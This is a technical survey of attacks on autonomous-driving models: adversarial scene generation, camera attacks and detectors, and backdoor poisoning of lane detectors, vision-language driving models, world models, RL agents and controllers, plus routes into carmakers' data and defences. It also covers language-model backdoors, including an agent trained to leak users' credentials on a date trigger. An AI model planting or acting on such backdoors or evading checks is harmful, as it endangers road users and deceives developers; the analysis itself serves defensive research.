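Better perception does not prevent a collision if the planner fails to react to what the car has already detected. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues studied two end-to-end planners in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), using NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator of dangerous situations. In 95.9% of DiffusionDrive's collisions, and 95.8% of SparseDrive's, the planner had detected the other vehicle before hitting it.

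In October 2026 the team published a way to train each planner on scenes aimed at its own weaknesses. The attack here is another car's driving, such as a sudden cut-in, rather than a crafted pattern. To find dangerous manoeuvres, the search needs gradients that run from the planned path back to the other car's steering and acceleration. Computing them through realistic video would have been far too expensive, so the team built a stand-in:

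π̂(b) = f(A(b))

Here b is a simple description of the scene from above, f is the planner's final stage with its weights fixed, and A is a small network trained to convert b into the format f takes as input. The search moved the other car until the stand-in was close to a collision. A separate program then searched for an escape path that would stay at least 4 metres from the attacker, allowing the planner one second to react. The team discarded the 15% of attacks for which no escape path existed.

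The team turned only 50 scenes per planner into realistic video and used the escape paths as the correct answers for further training. The search took about 30 hours of GPU time for each planner, and producing the videos took another 70. They compared the results with those from three other ways of making 50 training scenes.

| Extra training scenes | SparseDrive, closed-loop collisions | DiffusionDrive, closed-loop collisions | DiffusionDrive, open-loop collisions |
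|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% | 1.67% |
| Recovery from the car's own drift | 23.8% | 34.7% | 0.86% |
| Scripted dangers | 17.9% | 34.3% | 0.78% |
| Close passes, not aimed at a planner | 19.1% | 38.8% | 0.63% |
| Aimed at the planner's own failures | 12.2% | 19.2% | 1.02% |

The last column comes from an open-loop test, which scores the planner's proposed path against a recording without the car following it. The close-pass scenes produced the safest version of DiffusionDrive by that measure, but in closed-loop driving that version crashed slightly more often than the original. The version with the fewest closed-loop crashes had the worst open-loop score of the four retrained ones.

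The open-loop test's design helps explain this. The other car passes close to the recorded car without hitting it, and the test counts the recorded path as correct even though that path does not react. A planner can therefore score well by learning to ignore the danger. The same caution applies to other tests that score a single plan, including DERAIL's collision rates. *RiskStage* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) can generate a dangerous scene in under two minutes, but its main training result, a relative reduction of 8.6% to 12.5% in open-loop collisions, needs the same caution.

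Training on scenes aimed at one planner helped another much less. When Seyam and colleagues trained DiffusionDrive on scenes aimed at SparseDrive, its collision rate fell by 6.7 percentage points instead of 18.3. A maker would probably need to repeat the search for scenes after major changes to its planner.

DiffusionDrive still crashed in 19.2% of these deliberately difficult scenes, which contained one hostile car and no pedestrians or cyclists. The team tested the retrained planners on NeuroNCAP's existing scenarios rather than running a new search against them, so the results do not show how the planners would perform against an adaptive attacker.

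### Detecting an attack during the drive

A runtime check looks for signs of trouble while the car is driving. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage camera attacks do, then built a detector for those attacks. They used two research driving programs, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a 1,130-metre route through dense simulated traffic.

The team altered the camera pictures in three ways. Blur imitated sound waves that disturb a camera's stabiliser, and coloured strips imitated electromagnetic interference. The third attack added faint pixel changes that make a detector report ghost objects. The attacker had no access to the driving programs. The test was closed-loop, and its driving score was

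score = share of the route completed × penalty

The penalty starts at 1. Each collision with a pedestrian multiplies it by 0.5, each collision with a vehicle by 0.6, and each red light run by 0.7.

Without an attack, Transfuser scored a perfect 100. With blur in every frame, it scored 0.13. With blur in only every fourth frame, it scored 18, the score that one pedestrian collision and two vehicle collisions would produce (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.18). Both programs also use lidar data, which the attacks did not alter. Fusion still did not protect them from heavy blur, so the protection it offers depends a good deal on how a model combines its sensors.

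Interfuser has a safety controller that limits the model's commands. Sahu and colleagues credit the controller with reducing the damage, but it also made the car drive slowly and stop unnecessarily. Without any attack, Interfuser broke no rules but ran out of time after 74% of the route, so it scored 74. In three of the 18 attack settings, it finished the route and scored 100. An attack is unlikely to have improved its driving, so chance must affect these scores a lot. The team gives one score per setting on a single route. The collapse under constant blur is probably real, but smaller differences between attacks may be due to chance.

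The detector compares pictures from three overlapping cameras and compares each set with the one just before it. Sahu and colleagues trained it on one route and tested it on another. It correctly identified all 2,670 attacked samples and raised no false alarms on 1,780 clean ones.

Those perfect results come from tests on the same three kinds of attack used in training. A different method, which looks for any unusual picture without learning particular attacks, partly separated blurred pictures from clean ones but did not separate the other two kinds. The detector might therefore miss an attack it has not learned. The team also assumed that the attacker did not know about the detector. They argue that adapting to it would require very precise control of sound or electromagnetic waves. That argument is plausible for the two attacks that use those waves, but not for the digital one.

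The test was also too small to show that false alarms would be rare enough. There were none in 1,780 clean samples, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.17% (at 95% confidence), or about 120 false alarms an hour at 20 frames a second. Another detector in the same comparison was 98.1% accurate overall but misjudged 2.5% of clean samples, or about 1,800 an hour at the same frame rate. A car could wait for several alarms in a row before reacting, but this would also delay its response to a real attack.

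Of Cao and colleagues' two defences against lidar removal, one correctly passed 82.5% of clean data and the other 99.98%. If a car ran each test on ten lidar scans a second, the first would raise about 6,300 false alarms an hour and the second about seven. Even seven would be far too many if the car stopped each time.

### Consistency over time and independent checks

Real objects follow physical rules. A parked car does not jump 3 metres sideways between frames, and a pedestrian does not travel at 50 km/h. A check based on these rules can reject a crude attack without training on examples of it.

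However, a patient attacker can evade such checks by making small changes over many frames. Suppose a check runs ten times a second and flags any object that shifts by more than 0.5 metres between frames. An attack that moves a car's apparent position by 0.1 metres per frame never triggers it, but after two seconds the position is wrong by 2 metres. The moving ghost in Zhang and colleagues' analysis would pass for a similar reason. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) notes that errors from crafted objects can persist over time and look plausible to the rest of the driving software. A car's memory can even help an attacker, since some production cars remember a false sign after a single detection.

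A check on the planned path can decide whether the path is safe without recognising the attack, as the programmed GPS rule did when it kept the car in its lane in Wong and colleagues' simulations. This works only if the check has its own source of information. Suppose an attack causes a dangerous plan on one approach in ten, and the check misses one dangerous plan in a hundred. If the errors of the planner and the check are independent, a dangerous plan gets through on one approach in a thousand. But if the attack has removed a pedestrian from an object list that both use, the check will approve every path through that pedestrian, and the rate stays at one in ten.

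For this reason, *What Would Trojans Do?* proposes tracking objects separately for each sensor before combining the results, and adding a monitor that estimates the probability that the sensors really disagree. The monitor can then compare a lidar track with a camera track that the same attack has not affected. Glare, heavy rain or a dirty lens can also make sensors disagree, so the monitor would need long tests in ordinary traffic as well as tests against adaptive attackers. Waymo does not appear to have published either kind of test for its own validation layer.

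The response to an alarm needs as much thought as the alarm itself. Sahu and colleagues suggest handing control to a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop, although they have not built one. An attacker could trigger such a system to block a road. Slowing down and leaving more space would be less disruptive if the alarm were false, but might not be enough if the car had failed to detect someone on a crossing.

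## How does poisoned training data plant a hidden fault?

An attacker who can alter the training data can choose a cue in advance, such as a patch of mud on the road, and add examples that link it to the wrong response. The car's developers then build in the fault when they train the model on those examples, so the attacker does not have to search for an input that fools the finished model.

### One optimisation inside another

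In data poisoning, the attacker makes changes Δ to the training data D, and the victim trains on the result. Training chooses the weights

θ*(D + Δ) = argmin over θ of L(θ, D + Δ)

where L is the training loss. The attacker looks for the changes that solve

max over Δ of F(θ*(D + Δ)), with Δ in S

F measures how well the trained model serves the attacker. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as changes to at most 1% of the examples. This is a two-level optimisation, because the attacker's problem contains the victim's. *BADControl* (Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) sets out its attack on a car's low-level controllers in this form.

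Finding an exact solution takes a lot of computation because every candidate Δ leads to a different trained model. Controllers have so few parameters that the team could compute how each data value affected the result, and the whole search took under ten seconds. Training a large network can take days, so attackers on driving models usually use a simpler method. They pick a trigger and a response, then add examples that pair the two, so that the model learns the link during ordinary training. Some first adjust the trigger using a fixed copy of the model. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) does this for models that control robots handling objects, and needs to poison only 1% of the data.

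An attacker's choice of F decides what kind of fault the model learns. If F is the model's error on ordinary inputs, the best attack makes the model worse at everything, for example by mixing up the labels. Burbano and colleagues point out that developers would notice such a controller and never use it. For a backdoor, F rewards the wrong response only when the trigger is present, and the attacker also needs good performance without it. A developer who trains on the poisoned data then minimises, without knowing it,

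(1 − p) · L(ordinary examples) + p · L(triggered examples)

where p is the poisoning rate. The first term keeps the model accurate in normal driving, and the second teaches it the backdoor.

### Wrong labels and correct-looking ones

The simplest backdoor uses wrong labels, such as "speed limit" on pictures of stop signs. Anyone who compares one of these pictures with its label can see the mistake.

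An attacker can avoid this by adding the trigger only to pictures of real speed limit signs and keeping the correct labels. However, training then does little to teach the model the trigger, because it can already recognize the signs by their numbers. Attackers therefore usually distort the signs in the pictures slightly, so that the trigger is easier to learn than the numbers.

An attacker can also poison a model that predicts video, which trains without written labels and treats whatever the camera recorded next as the correct answer. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) edited a delivery rider into the earlier frames of driving clips and left the later frames unchanged. A model trained on these clips learns that this rider vanishes, even though every later frame is a genuine recording.

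### Why ordinary accuracy survives

A very small model shows how a rare cue can take hold. Suppose a lane detector estimates the position of a lane line as

position = ordinary estimate + w · z

where z is 1 if the picture contains a certain kind of mud patch and 0 if it does not. Training sets the weight w. The attacker adds the mud to a share p of the pictures and moves the line 60 pixels to one side in their labels. If the ordinary estimate is right, the part of the average squared error that depends on w is

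p · (w − 60)²

This is smallest at w = 60, whether p is 10% or 1%. The value of z is 0 in all the other pictures, so w has no effect on them and they don't pull it back towards zero. A smaller p only makes the slope gentler, so w takes longer to reach 60 and training may end before it does.

Lookalikes weaken the attack. If a share q of the pictures contains similar mud with correct labels, the error becomes

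p · (w − 60)² + q · w²

and the minimum moves to w = 60p / (p + q). With p and q both at 1%, w settles at 30. The trigger then moves the line only half as far as the attacker wanted, and ordinary muddy roads also produce errors of 30 pixels, which might give the attack away. A real network has many more features to work with and can often learn to tell the two kinds of mud apart.

*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested different poisoning rates on two public lane detectors, LaneATT and RESA. The tests used street pictures from CULane, a public collection, with labels that moved the lane lines by 60 pixels. The table shows the share of lane points each model got wrong on ordinary pictures, and the share it put where the attacker wanted on pictures with the trigger.

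| Poisoning rate | LaneATT, ordinary errors | LaneATT, moved by trigger | RESA, ordinary errors | RESA, moved by trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | – | 21.0% | – |
| 1% | 24.7% | 64.3% | 20.0% | 68.2% |
| 3% | 24.9% | 72.2% | 20.8% | 74.9% |
| 5% | 24.9% | 73.5% | 20.9% | 75.5% |
| 10% | 25.8% | 74.2% | 22.6% | 76.9% |
| 15% | 26.8% | 73.1% | 22.8% | 76.5% |

With 1% of the pictures poisoned, both models made slightly fewer ordinary errors than the unpoisoned versions. The difference is probably chance variation between training runs, but a developer who checked only overall accuracy would have no reason to worry. Even poisoning 15% of the pictures added less than two percentage points of error.

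The trigger's success rate levels off at around 75%, which is probably close to the highest rate possible. A model has to find a lane line before it can put the line in the wrong place, and with 10% poisoning LaneATT found 74.2% of the points on ordinary pictures. The trigger had no effect on an unpoisoned LaneATT, which got 25.0% of the points wrong with or without it.

### From a sticky note to mud and cones

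The best-known early backdoor was in a road-sign detector, described in the 2017 paper BadNets by Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg. They added small sticker-like marks to training pictures of stop signs and relabelled the pictures as speed-limit signs. The trained model still recognised ordinary signs about as well as one trained on clean data, but it mistook most marked stop signs for speed-limit signs. When the team put a yellow sticky note on a real stop sign and photographed it, the model made the same mistake.

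Later researchers often use a plain BadNets-style square as a baseline, and it tends to do poorly on newer models. In Liao and colleagues' tests with 10% of the training data poisoned, a white square in the corner of the picture moved 47.4% of LaneATT's lane points, compared with 74.2% for their own trigger. A square in a fixed corner is a weaker test than a mark on the sign itself, so these results do not show that the 2017 BadNets attack would fail today.

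Liao and colleagues wanted triggers that look normal on a road. Their method, DBALD, uses an image generator to add a little mud or a traffic cone to the training pictures. It places the trigger where a change would affect the lane detector most, which it computes using a clean model of the same design. The attacker therefore has to know which design the victim will use. This placement raised the success rate of mud triggers on LaneATT only moderately, from 68.5% with random placement to 74.2%.

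Across four lane detectors, again with 10% poisoning, the trigger shifted 68.2% to 76.9% of the lane points in CULane's pictures. Ordinary accuracy fell by 0.8 to 3.1 percentage points. The team also trained versions in which the trigger rotated the lane lines or made them disappear.

To test the attack physically, the researchers put real cones on four closed roads and took 100 photographs by day and night. The attack success rate was 57%. The test shows that real objects can trigger the backdoor, but it didn't measure how a vehicle would behave, because no car steered by the model's output.

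The cones had different shapes and colours, and none had appeared in the training data. A backdoor that responds to such varied cones would probably also respond to some at ordinary roadworks. That would make the model more dangerous, since it could fail with no attacker nearby, but also make the fault easier to discover.

### Reflections that slow an answer

A backdoor can do harm by delaying a model's answer, even if the answer is correct. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model answer too late in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*. They overlaid faint reflections of objects such as bicycles and buses on front-camera pictures from DriveLM, a collection of driving scenes with questions and answers. They then added a long, irrelevant opening to the answers for those pictures, either a funny story or a notice that the model was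 out of date.

The team trained two vision-language models, Qwen2-VL and LLaMA-Adapter, with 10% of the pictures poisoned. They counted an attack as successful if the model's answer began with the irrelevant text. The success rate depended heavily on the reflected object and the text. It ranged from 0% to 46% on Qwen2-VL and from 13% to 43% on LLaMA-Adapter.

Those are low rates for a backdoor, and they were much lower when a smaller share of the pictures was poisoned. With 5% poisoning, LLaMA-Adapter gave the long answer in 2.9% of cases for bicycle reflections and 0.7% for cars. With 20%, the rates were 70.9% and 61.2%. The share of poisoned pictures mattered much more here than in lane detection, perhaps because the reflections were faint and ordinary pictures contain similar ones from windows and wet roads. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the paper gives identical results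 for the two kinds of text at every poisoning rate except 10%.

Liu and colleagues also report no results for an unpoisoned model, so it is hard to judge how much the poisoning harmed normal performance. LLaMA-Adapter's overall quality score was 57.8 out of 100 for bicycles at 5% poisoning, when the backdoor barely worked, and 55.3 at 20%. Qwen2-VL's score varied from 27 to 54 between triggers, but the results don't show how much of that variation the poisoning caused.

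The team inferred the delay from the length of the answers rather than timing it. In one case, LLaMA-Adapter's answers averaged 177 words without the trigger and 229 with it. At 20 words a second, the extra 52 words would take 2.6 seconds, in which a car at 30 mph would travel about 35 metres. Only 28% of the triggered answers contained the story, so the delay for those answers was probably much longer than the average.

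However, a model that normally writes 177 words is already too slow to decide when to brake. In a design like Waymo's, a longer answer would delay only a hint to the faster system that controls the car. The reflections were also added digitally to recorded pictures, and nobody has shown that an attacker could produce a suitable one on a real windscreen or camera.

### Graffiti and a change of language

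*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines a trigger in the picture with one in the text. The team used an image generator to add graffiti to walls in the DriveLM pictures and translated the accompanying questions from English into another language, such as Chinese. The poisoned examples taught two sizes of a driving model called DriveVLM to give the attacker's chosen answer when both triggers were present.

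According to the paper's summary, the attack needs 10% poisoning to reach a 90% success rate, but the introduction gives an average of 90% "even at low 2.5% poisoning rates". In the results, the attack's success rate on the larger model was 75% with 2.5% poisoning, 95% with 5% and 100% with 10%, and 90% is the average of those three rates. On the smaller model, the rates were 75%, 85% and 100%.

These rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests the team tested only about 20 triggered examples. If so, the difference between 75% and 95% is four examples.

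Most of the effect came from translating the question. When Wang and colleagues used only the translated question as the trigger, the average success rate was 85% on the smaller model and 95% on the larger one. With only the graffiti, the rates were 30% and 12%, respectively. On the larger model, adding graffiti to the translation lowered the average from 95% to 90%.

This limits what someone at the roadside could do, because they could paint a wall but couldn't control the language of the question, which comes from the car's software or perhaps from a passenger. The language could also change innocently if a passenger prefers to speak Chinese. The team tested everything on edited pictures and text, without a real or simulated vehicle.

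Wang and colleagues also argue that the poisoning improved the model's normal answers, but their evidence is too mixed to show this. They used several standard scores to compare the answers with reference texts. On the smaller model, BLEU-1, which counts matching words, rose from 62.0 to between 63.5 and 65.5. But ROUGE-L, which measures matching word sequences, fell from 72.0 to about 70, and a third score, CIDEr, also fell. The changes are small enough that a developer might overlook them.

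### A rider who vanishes from the forecast

Shuai and colleagues attacked a world model, which uses recent camera frames to predict what the scene will look like next. A separate action module plans the car's path from the world model's internal description of that future. If the world model predicts an empty road, the action module receives no signal to brake.

The trigger was an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet. Each clip had four input frames and four frames for the model to predict, and the rider appeared only in the input frames. The team trained VaViM, a public world model, on nuScenes clips, 5% of them poisoned, and then trained the action module on only clean data.

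When the rider was visible in all four observed frames, the poisoned model left him out of every predicted frame in 92.5% of clips, compared with 18.8% for an unpoisoned model. The poisoned system's action module planned to keep going when it should have slowed or stopped in 90.3% of clips, compared with 17.5% for the unpoisoned system. Both failures occurred in 86.2% of clips. Halving the poisoning rate to 2.5% reduced that figure to 70.0%.

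The action module had only clean training data, so the result shows that a fault can pass from one part of a driving system to another. A developer who inspected the recorded paths used to train that module would find nothing wrong.

The poisoned model performed no worse on ordinary clips. Its predicted frames were closer to real recordings than the unpoisoned model's, and its planned paths were slightly closer to the human driver's. But it also erased a rider in blue clothes in 34.2% of clips and a yellow bicycle in 39.9%, though the attacker had targeted neither. If the unpoisoned model erases these about as often as it erases the yellow rider, the poisoning roughly doubled the risk to people the attacker had not targeted.

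The researchers edited the rider into recorded clips, and no car drove the planned paths, even in simulation. The size of the test is also unclear, as the paper lists only 28 poisoned clips set aside for validation at the 5% rate.

### The movements of other cars

A trigger can be the way other cars drive, not just something an attacker paints or prints. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) used triggers of this kind in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*. In one version, the victim car swerves left when two cars overtake it at the same moment, one on each side.

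The driving models learned by offline reinforcement learning. In this method, a model trains on recorded drives in which every step has a reward, and learns to choose actions that lead to high total rewards. In 10% of the recordings, the attacker inserted the two cars' manoeuvre, replaced the victim's action with a sudden left turn and altered the reward to match.

Poisoned recordings alone made the models swerve far too easily. A single overtaking car looks much like half of the trigger, and similar but harmless manoeuvres made the car fail 78% to 100% of its trips. The team therefore added an equal number of decoys, which showed manoeuvres that almost matched the trigger while the victim drove normally. The failure rate for such manoeuvres dropped to between 0% and 13%. The decoys have the same role as the correctly labelled muddy pictures in the small lane model, except that the attacker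 adds them on purpose to make the backdoor more precise.

Chen and colleagues tested three manoeuvres as triggers on easy, medium and hard routes, with 100 trips for each combination. With the trigger, the car failed to reach its destination in 56% to 100% of trips. Without it, the poisoned models failed in 0% to 34%, compared with 0% to 23% for clean models. The simultaneous overtake was the most reliable trigger, and the car failed on every trip with it on all three kinds of route. The paper's tables are inconsistent about which of the other results belong to medium routes and which to hard ones.

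The backdoor's effect also depended on the training method. A model that simply imitated the recorded actions failed 31% of hard trips with the trigger and 35% without it, so the backdoor had no visible effect on that model.

These were closed-loop tests, in which the simulated car actually left the road or crashed. But the simulator gave the model a list of speeds, headings and distances instead of camera images. A real car would first have to track both overtaking vehicles correctly, and nobody has tested the attack on one.

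### A backdoor in a handful of numbers

An attacker can plant a backdoor even in the last stage of the driving stack, although engineers program it and it has very few adjustable parts. A PID controller has just three constants, one for each kind of error it corrects. Engineers increasingly choose them from recorded driving data, so an attacker who alters the recordings can alter the constants. These can then make the car overreact to a particular rhythm, though three numbers cannot store a picture of a trigger. Similarly, small pushes on a playground swing build up into a large movement if they come at the right intervals, and have little effect otherwise.

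Burbano and colleagues measured this overreaction by

G = max over ω of (size of the response at ω ÷ size of the disturbance at ω)

where ω is the frequency of the disturbance. Engineers normally try to keep G low. The attacker looks for small changes to the data that make it as high as possible while leaving the car stable in normal driving. In one lane-keeping test, the clean controller had a G of 1. Altering 10% of the data values raised it to about 2.5. With changes 40% as large to the same share of the data, G rose only to about 1.1, so an attacker who wants to make smaller changes has to alter more of the data.

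The team tested the attack in the CARLA simulator on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. The attacker drove the first of three cars in a line and repeatedly sped up and slowed down. The middle car copied these speed changes, and the poisoned car behind it responded too strongly and too late. In one run, the poisoned car was still speeding up after the middle car had begun to brake, and the two collided with a speed difference of about 19 km/h, without involving the attacker's car.

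Burbano and colleagues tested two common types of controller, PID and LQR. When the attacker's acceleration stayed at or below 3 m/s², the poisoned car crashed in 33% of runs with PID and 78% with LQR. With accelerations from 3.5 to 5 m/s², it crashed in every run with both. Cars with clean controllers never crashed. Moderate random errors in the attacker's rhythm did not change the number of crashes.

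For lane keeping, the trigger was a series of patches on the road that made the measured lane position swing from side to side. The team set the strength of the disturbance so that a car with a clean controller would just touch the line. The poisoned car crossed the line by 62% of the car's width with the PID controller and by 43% with LQR.

In normal driving, the poisoned cruise control kept a safe distance. An automated search for dangerous manoeuvres found one crash in 30 attempts with the poisoned PID controller and none in 30 with LQR. The search always chose the action that immediately brought the cars closer to a collision, whereas this attack first lets the gap between them grow. Ordinary stop-and-go traffic might occasionally match the attack's rhythm by accident.

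The team also showed the attack on two small robotic vehicles in a laboratory. One followed the other at about 1 metre per second, using lidar to measure the gap. When the front robot changed its speed in the right rhythm, a following robot with a poisoned controller ran into it in 50% of trials with the smallest speed changes and in all trials with larger ones. The following robot never did so with a clean controller. Neither robot had the emergency braking that many cars have, which might prevent the collision if it were separate from the poisoned cruise control.

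## Could a production driving model be poisoned without anyone noticing?

In the backdoor experiments on driving models, researchers added altered examples to training sets they controlled. A real attacker would have to get such examples into a carmaker's data, or altered weights into its software, without the carmaker noticing. Carmakers publish little about their screening, so outsiders can describe the checks a carmaker could run but not how well it runs them.

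### Ways into the training data

Poisoning a public dataset requires the least access. Anyone can post a picture and caption online, and a company that scrapes the web for training data may collect them. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) points out that the cleaning software for such collections is designed to remove duplicates and obvious errors, not to stop attackers. A curated driving collection such as nuScenes is harder to poison. The attacker would have to change the publisher's files or persuade a maker to download an altered copy, and comparing that copy with the publisher's original would expose the change.

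A dishonest worker at a labelling contractor could move lane lines or leave pedestrians out of the labels, but usually cannot edit the pictures, so the trigger has to be something already in them, such as a yellow helmet. A maker can give the same clip to two labellers and compare their work. It can also check labels against lidar, because a pedestrian missing from the labels still appears in the point cloud. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) mentions that attackers could infiltrate contractors, but adds that researchers have studied this route less than poisoned web pages.

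A customer could poison the training data by driving their own car, without access to the maker's computers. If a model learns by copying human drivers, the recorded steering is treated as the correct answer, so a customer who repeatedly swerved at a certain arrangement of cones would supply both the trigger and the response. However, the customer could not choose which clips the maker collects, and the maker can discard erratic driving or limit how many clips it takes from one car. Some backdoors also cannot be staged on the road. The vanishing delivery rider required edited video because a real rider cannot disappear between frames.

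An insider with permission to change the training data has the most direct access. They may also be able to change the labels, the training code or the finished weights, and filters for outside data would miss any changes made after filtering. The main obstacles are ordinary security measures, such as requiring a second person to approve each change and keeping a log that the insider cannot edit.

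### Ways into the weights

Many developers start from a model that somebody else has trained and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller amount of their own data. An attacker who publishes such a model controls all of its original training. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) notes that users often choose downloaded models by their benchmark scores, and a backdoored model can score well. A carmaker could avoid this risk by training everything itself, or reduce it by using only models from suppliers it trusts.

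Some researchers propose federated learning, in which each car trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes in the weights, not its recordings, to a server that combines updates from many cars. This protects customers' privacy, but the maker cannot inspect the data behind an update. To submit a poisoned update, an attacker needs control of the training software in at least one car.

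Plain averaging of cars' updates gives one dishonest car a lot of influence. Suppose four cars send changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 to a weight, and a fifth sends 100. The average is 20.8, but the median is still 1.0. *An Empirical Analysis of Secure Federated Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Applications* (Mia and Amini, 2025) compared 14 ways of combining updates, using traffic-light pictures and 20 simulated cars, 5 of them under the attacker's control. When the attacker planted a backdoor in those 5 cars' data and then enlarged their updates, accuracy with plain averaging fell from 99.7% to 51.3%, while several more robust methods stayed above 99%.

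Those figures measure accuracy only on ordinary pictures, so a model with 99% accuracy could still contain a working backdoor. The robust methods also assume that most cars have not been compromised. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) acknowledges that its filter offers no guarantee if an attacker compromises too much of the fleet, which could happen if all the cars run the same vulnerable software.

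### A share of the data or a number of examples?

Papers on poisoning usually report the percentage of training data that was poisoned, but the amount of work this takes an attacker depends on the size of the dataset. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, 1% was five of 500 robot demonstrations, and the attacker also controlled the fine-tuning. In a dataset of a million driving clips, 1% is 10,000 clips. If an attacker really needed 1%, a large fleet's data would be hard for an outsider to poison.

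For language models, the number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share. Souly and colleagues trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

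The small lane detector from the previous section helps explain how this can happen. Its weight w moves the lane line when the picture contains a certain mud patch, and the attacker wants w to reach 60. Suppose w starts at 0 and each poisoned picture closes a fraction a of the remaining gap. Pictures without mud leave w alone, so after n poisoned pictures

w = 60 · (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ)

The formula doesn't include the total number of pictures. With a = 0.01, w reaches about 38 after 100 poisoned pictures and 55 after 250, whether there are ten thousand clean pictures or ten million.

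The formula ignores the effect of correctly labelled lookalikes. Suppose one clean picture in a thousand contains similar mud. A million pictures would then include about 1,000 correct examples alongside the attacker's 250, and with enough training w would settle near 60 × 250/1,250 = 12. With ten million pictures, it would settle near 1.5. More data therefore protects the model if it includes more lookalikes. Souly and colleagues used a phrase that would hardly ever appear in ordinary text, whereas mud, cones and delivery riders are common on roads. An attacker could greatly reduce the dilution by choosing a rarer object, or a rare combination of common ones.

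There is also some evidence from pictures. Carlini and Terzis used a small patch as the trigger to poison a model that learns to match pictures with captions, the kind of training behind the image networks in several driving models. With 300 poisoned pictures, the backdoor was about equally strong in datasets of 50,000 to 3 million pictures. With 75, it weakened once the dataset passed a million. Larger models were easier to poison than small ones. These were 2021 models and the patch was digital, but the result shows that a near-constant number of poisoned examples can work with pictures as well as text.

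The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on what the attacker wants the model to learn. Pallakonda and colleagues trained a software agent to send a user's credentials to an attacker once the date reached a chosen year. Across 161 training runs, the agent never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned conversations, even when those made up almost half the data. The backdoor became common from about 1,000. When poisoned conversations outnumbered clean ones, the agent often misbehaved without the trigger as well, which made the fault easier to find.

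Results on driving models and related vision models do not show whether a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data. *CIS-BA* (2025) reports that the success of its attack on an object detector levelled off once poisoned pictures exceeded 0.9% of the training set. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) found that three kinds of backdoor worked at 1% poisoning but not at all at 0.1%. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), picture triggers that did poorly at 1% became reliable at about 5%. These tests changed the poisoning rate without separately changing the amount of clean data, so the number and share of poisoned examples rose together. Nobody seems to have published a driving-model experiment that separates the two, for example by keeping 500 poisoned clips while increasing the clean ones from ten thousand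 to a million.

Driving may also need more poisoned examples because a physical trigger's appearance changes with distance and lighting. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) tested an earlier backdoor on a small wheeled robot with a camera and lidar. Even with 5% of the training data poisoned, the trigger worked in only 34.5% of trials. The paper attributes this to the trigger's fixed pattern, which was unreliable when its appearance on camera changed.

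If a few hundred poisoned clips were enough, spot checks would offer little protection. A reviewer who watched 1,000 random clips from a million would have about a 22% chance of seeing at least one of 250 poisoned ones. With 10,000 poisoned clips, the reviewer would almost certainly see several. Engineers also seek out unusual scenes instead of choosing training clips at random. They may train on those scenes more often, which could multiply the effect of a strange-looking poisoned clip, but they may also examine them more closely.

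### Why test miles miss a dormant fault

As with the lane detectors, a backdoor barely changes ordinary test scores. Pallakonda and colleagues' larger poisoned agent had an average score within 0.6 points of the original model's on 18 benchmarks. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), poisoning lowered accuracy on small pictures of digits and clothes by at most 3.3 percentage points.

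Driving more test miles helps only if the trigger turns up by chance. If it appears r times per mile on average, the probability of never meeting it in M miles is

e^(−rM)

A ten-million-mile test has a 90% chance of missing a trigger that appears once in 100 million miles. If the trigger is a printed pattern that doesn't exist until the attacker puts it up, no amount of driving before then will reveal it. A fleet's lifetime mileage also covers many software versions, and miles driven before the poisoned version was installed provide no evidence about that version. Even if a test car did encounter the trigger, a single swerve would look like an ordinary mistake.

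Testing can also miss the fault because developers often split one collection of pictures into training and test sets. If an attacker poisoned the collection before the split, some test pictures contain the trigger and have the attacker's wrong labels, so the backdoored model scores well on them. A test set from a separate source, with labels from different people, avoids this problem.

### Looking for poison

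The most basic defence is to know where each piece of data came from. US security agencies and their partners issued guidance in May 2025, available on the FBI's IC3 website, that recommends recording the data's provenance, meaning its origin and every later change, and using digital signatures. According to the NSA, the US electronic intelligence agency, signatures can authenticate trusted revisions. If someone alters a signed file, the signature no longer matches. But a signature cannot show that a labeller lied before the maker signed the file. Provenance records still help then, because a maker that finds one bad label can trace everything else from the same labeller.

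Developers can also search the training data for unusual examples. They run the data through a model and record its activations, the numbers inside the network. The model may label both a normal speed limit sign and a stop sign with a trigger as "speed limit", but it uses different internal features for each, so their activations form separate clusters. This works best for models that sort pictures into a few classes, and models that plan a path don't have such classes. An unusual cluster may also contain rare but genuine scenes, such as overturned lorries, that the developer most needs to keep.

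Similar tests can run on a finished model. *Test-Time Attention Purification* measures whether something in the picture draws a vision-language model's attention away from the text. With 1% of the data poisoned, it detected 97% of inputs with a trigger. *EntropyScan* (2026) looks for abnormal attention patterns across a whole model instead of checking each input. In tests with 0.14% to 5.71% of the data poisoned, it worked best on backdoors with high success rates. A maker could therefore miss a backdoor that works only occasionally, which would still be serious in a car.

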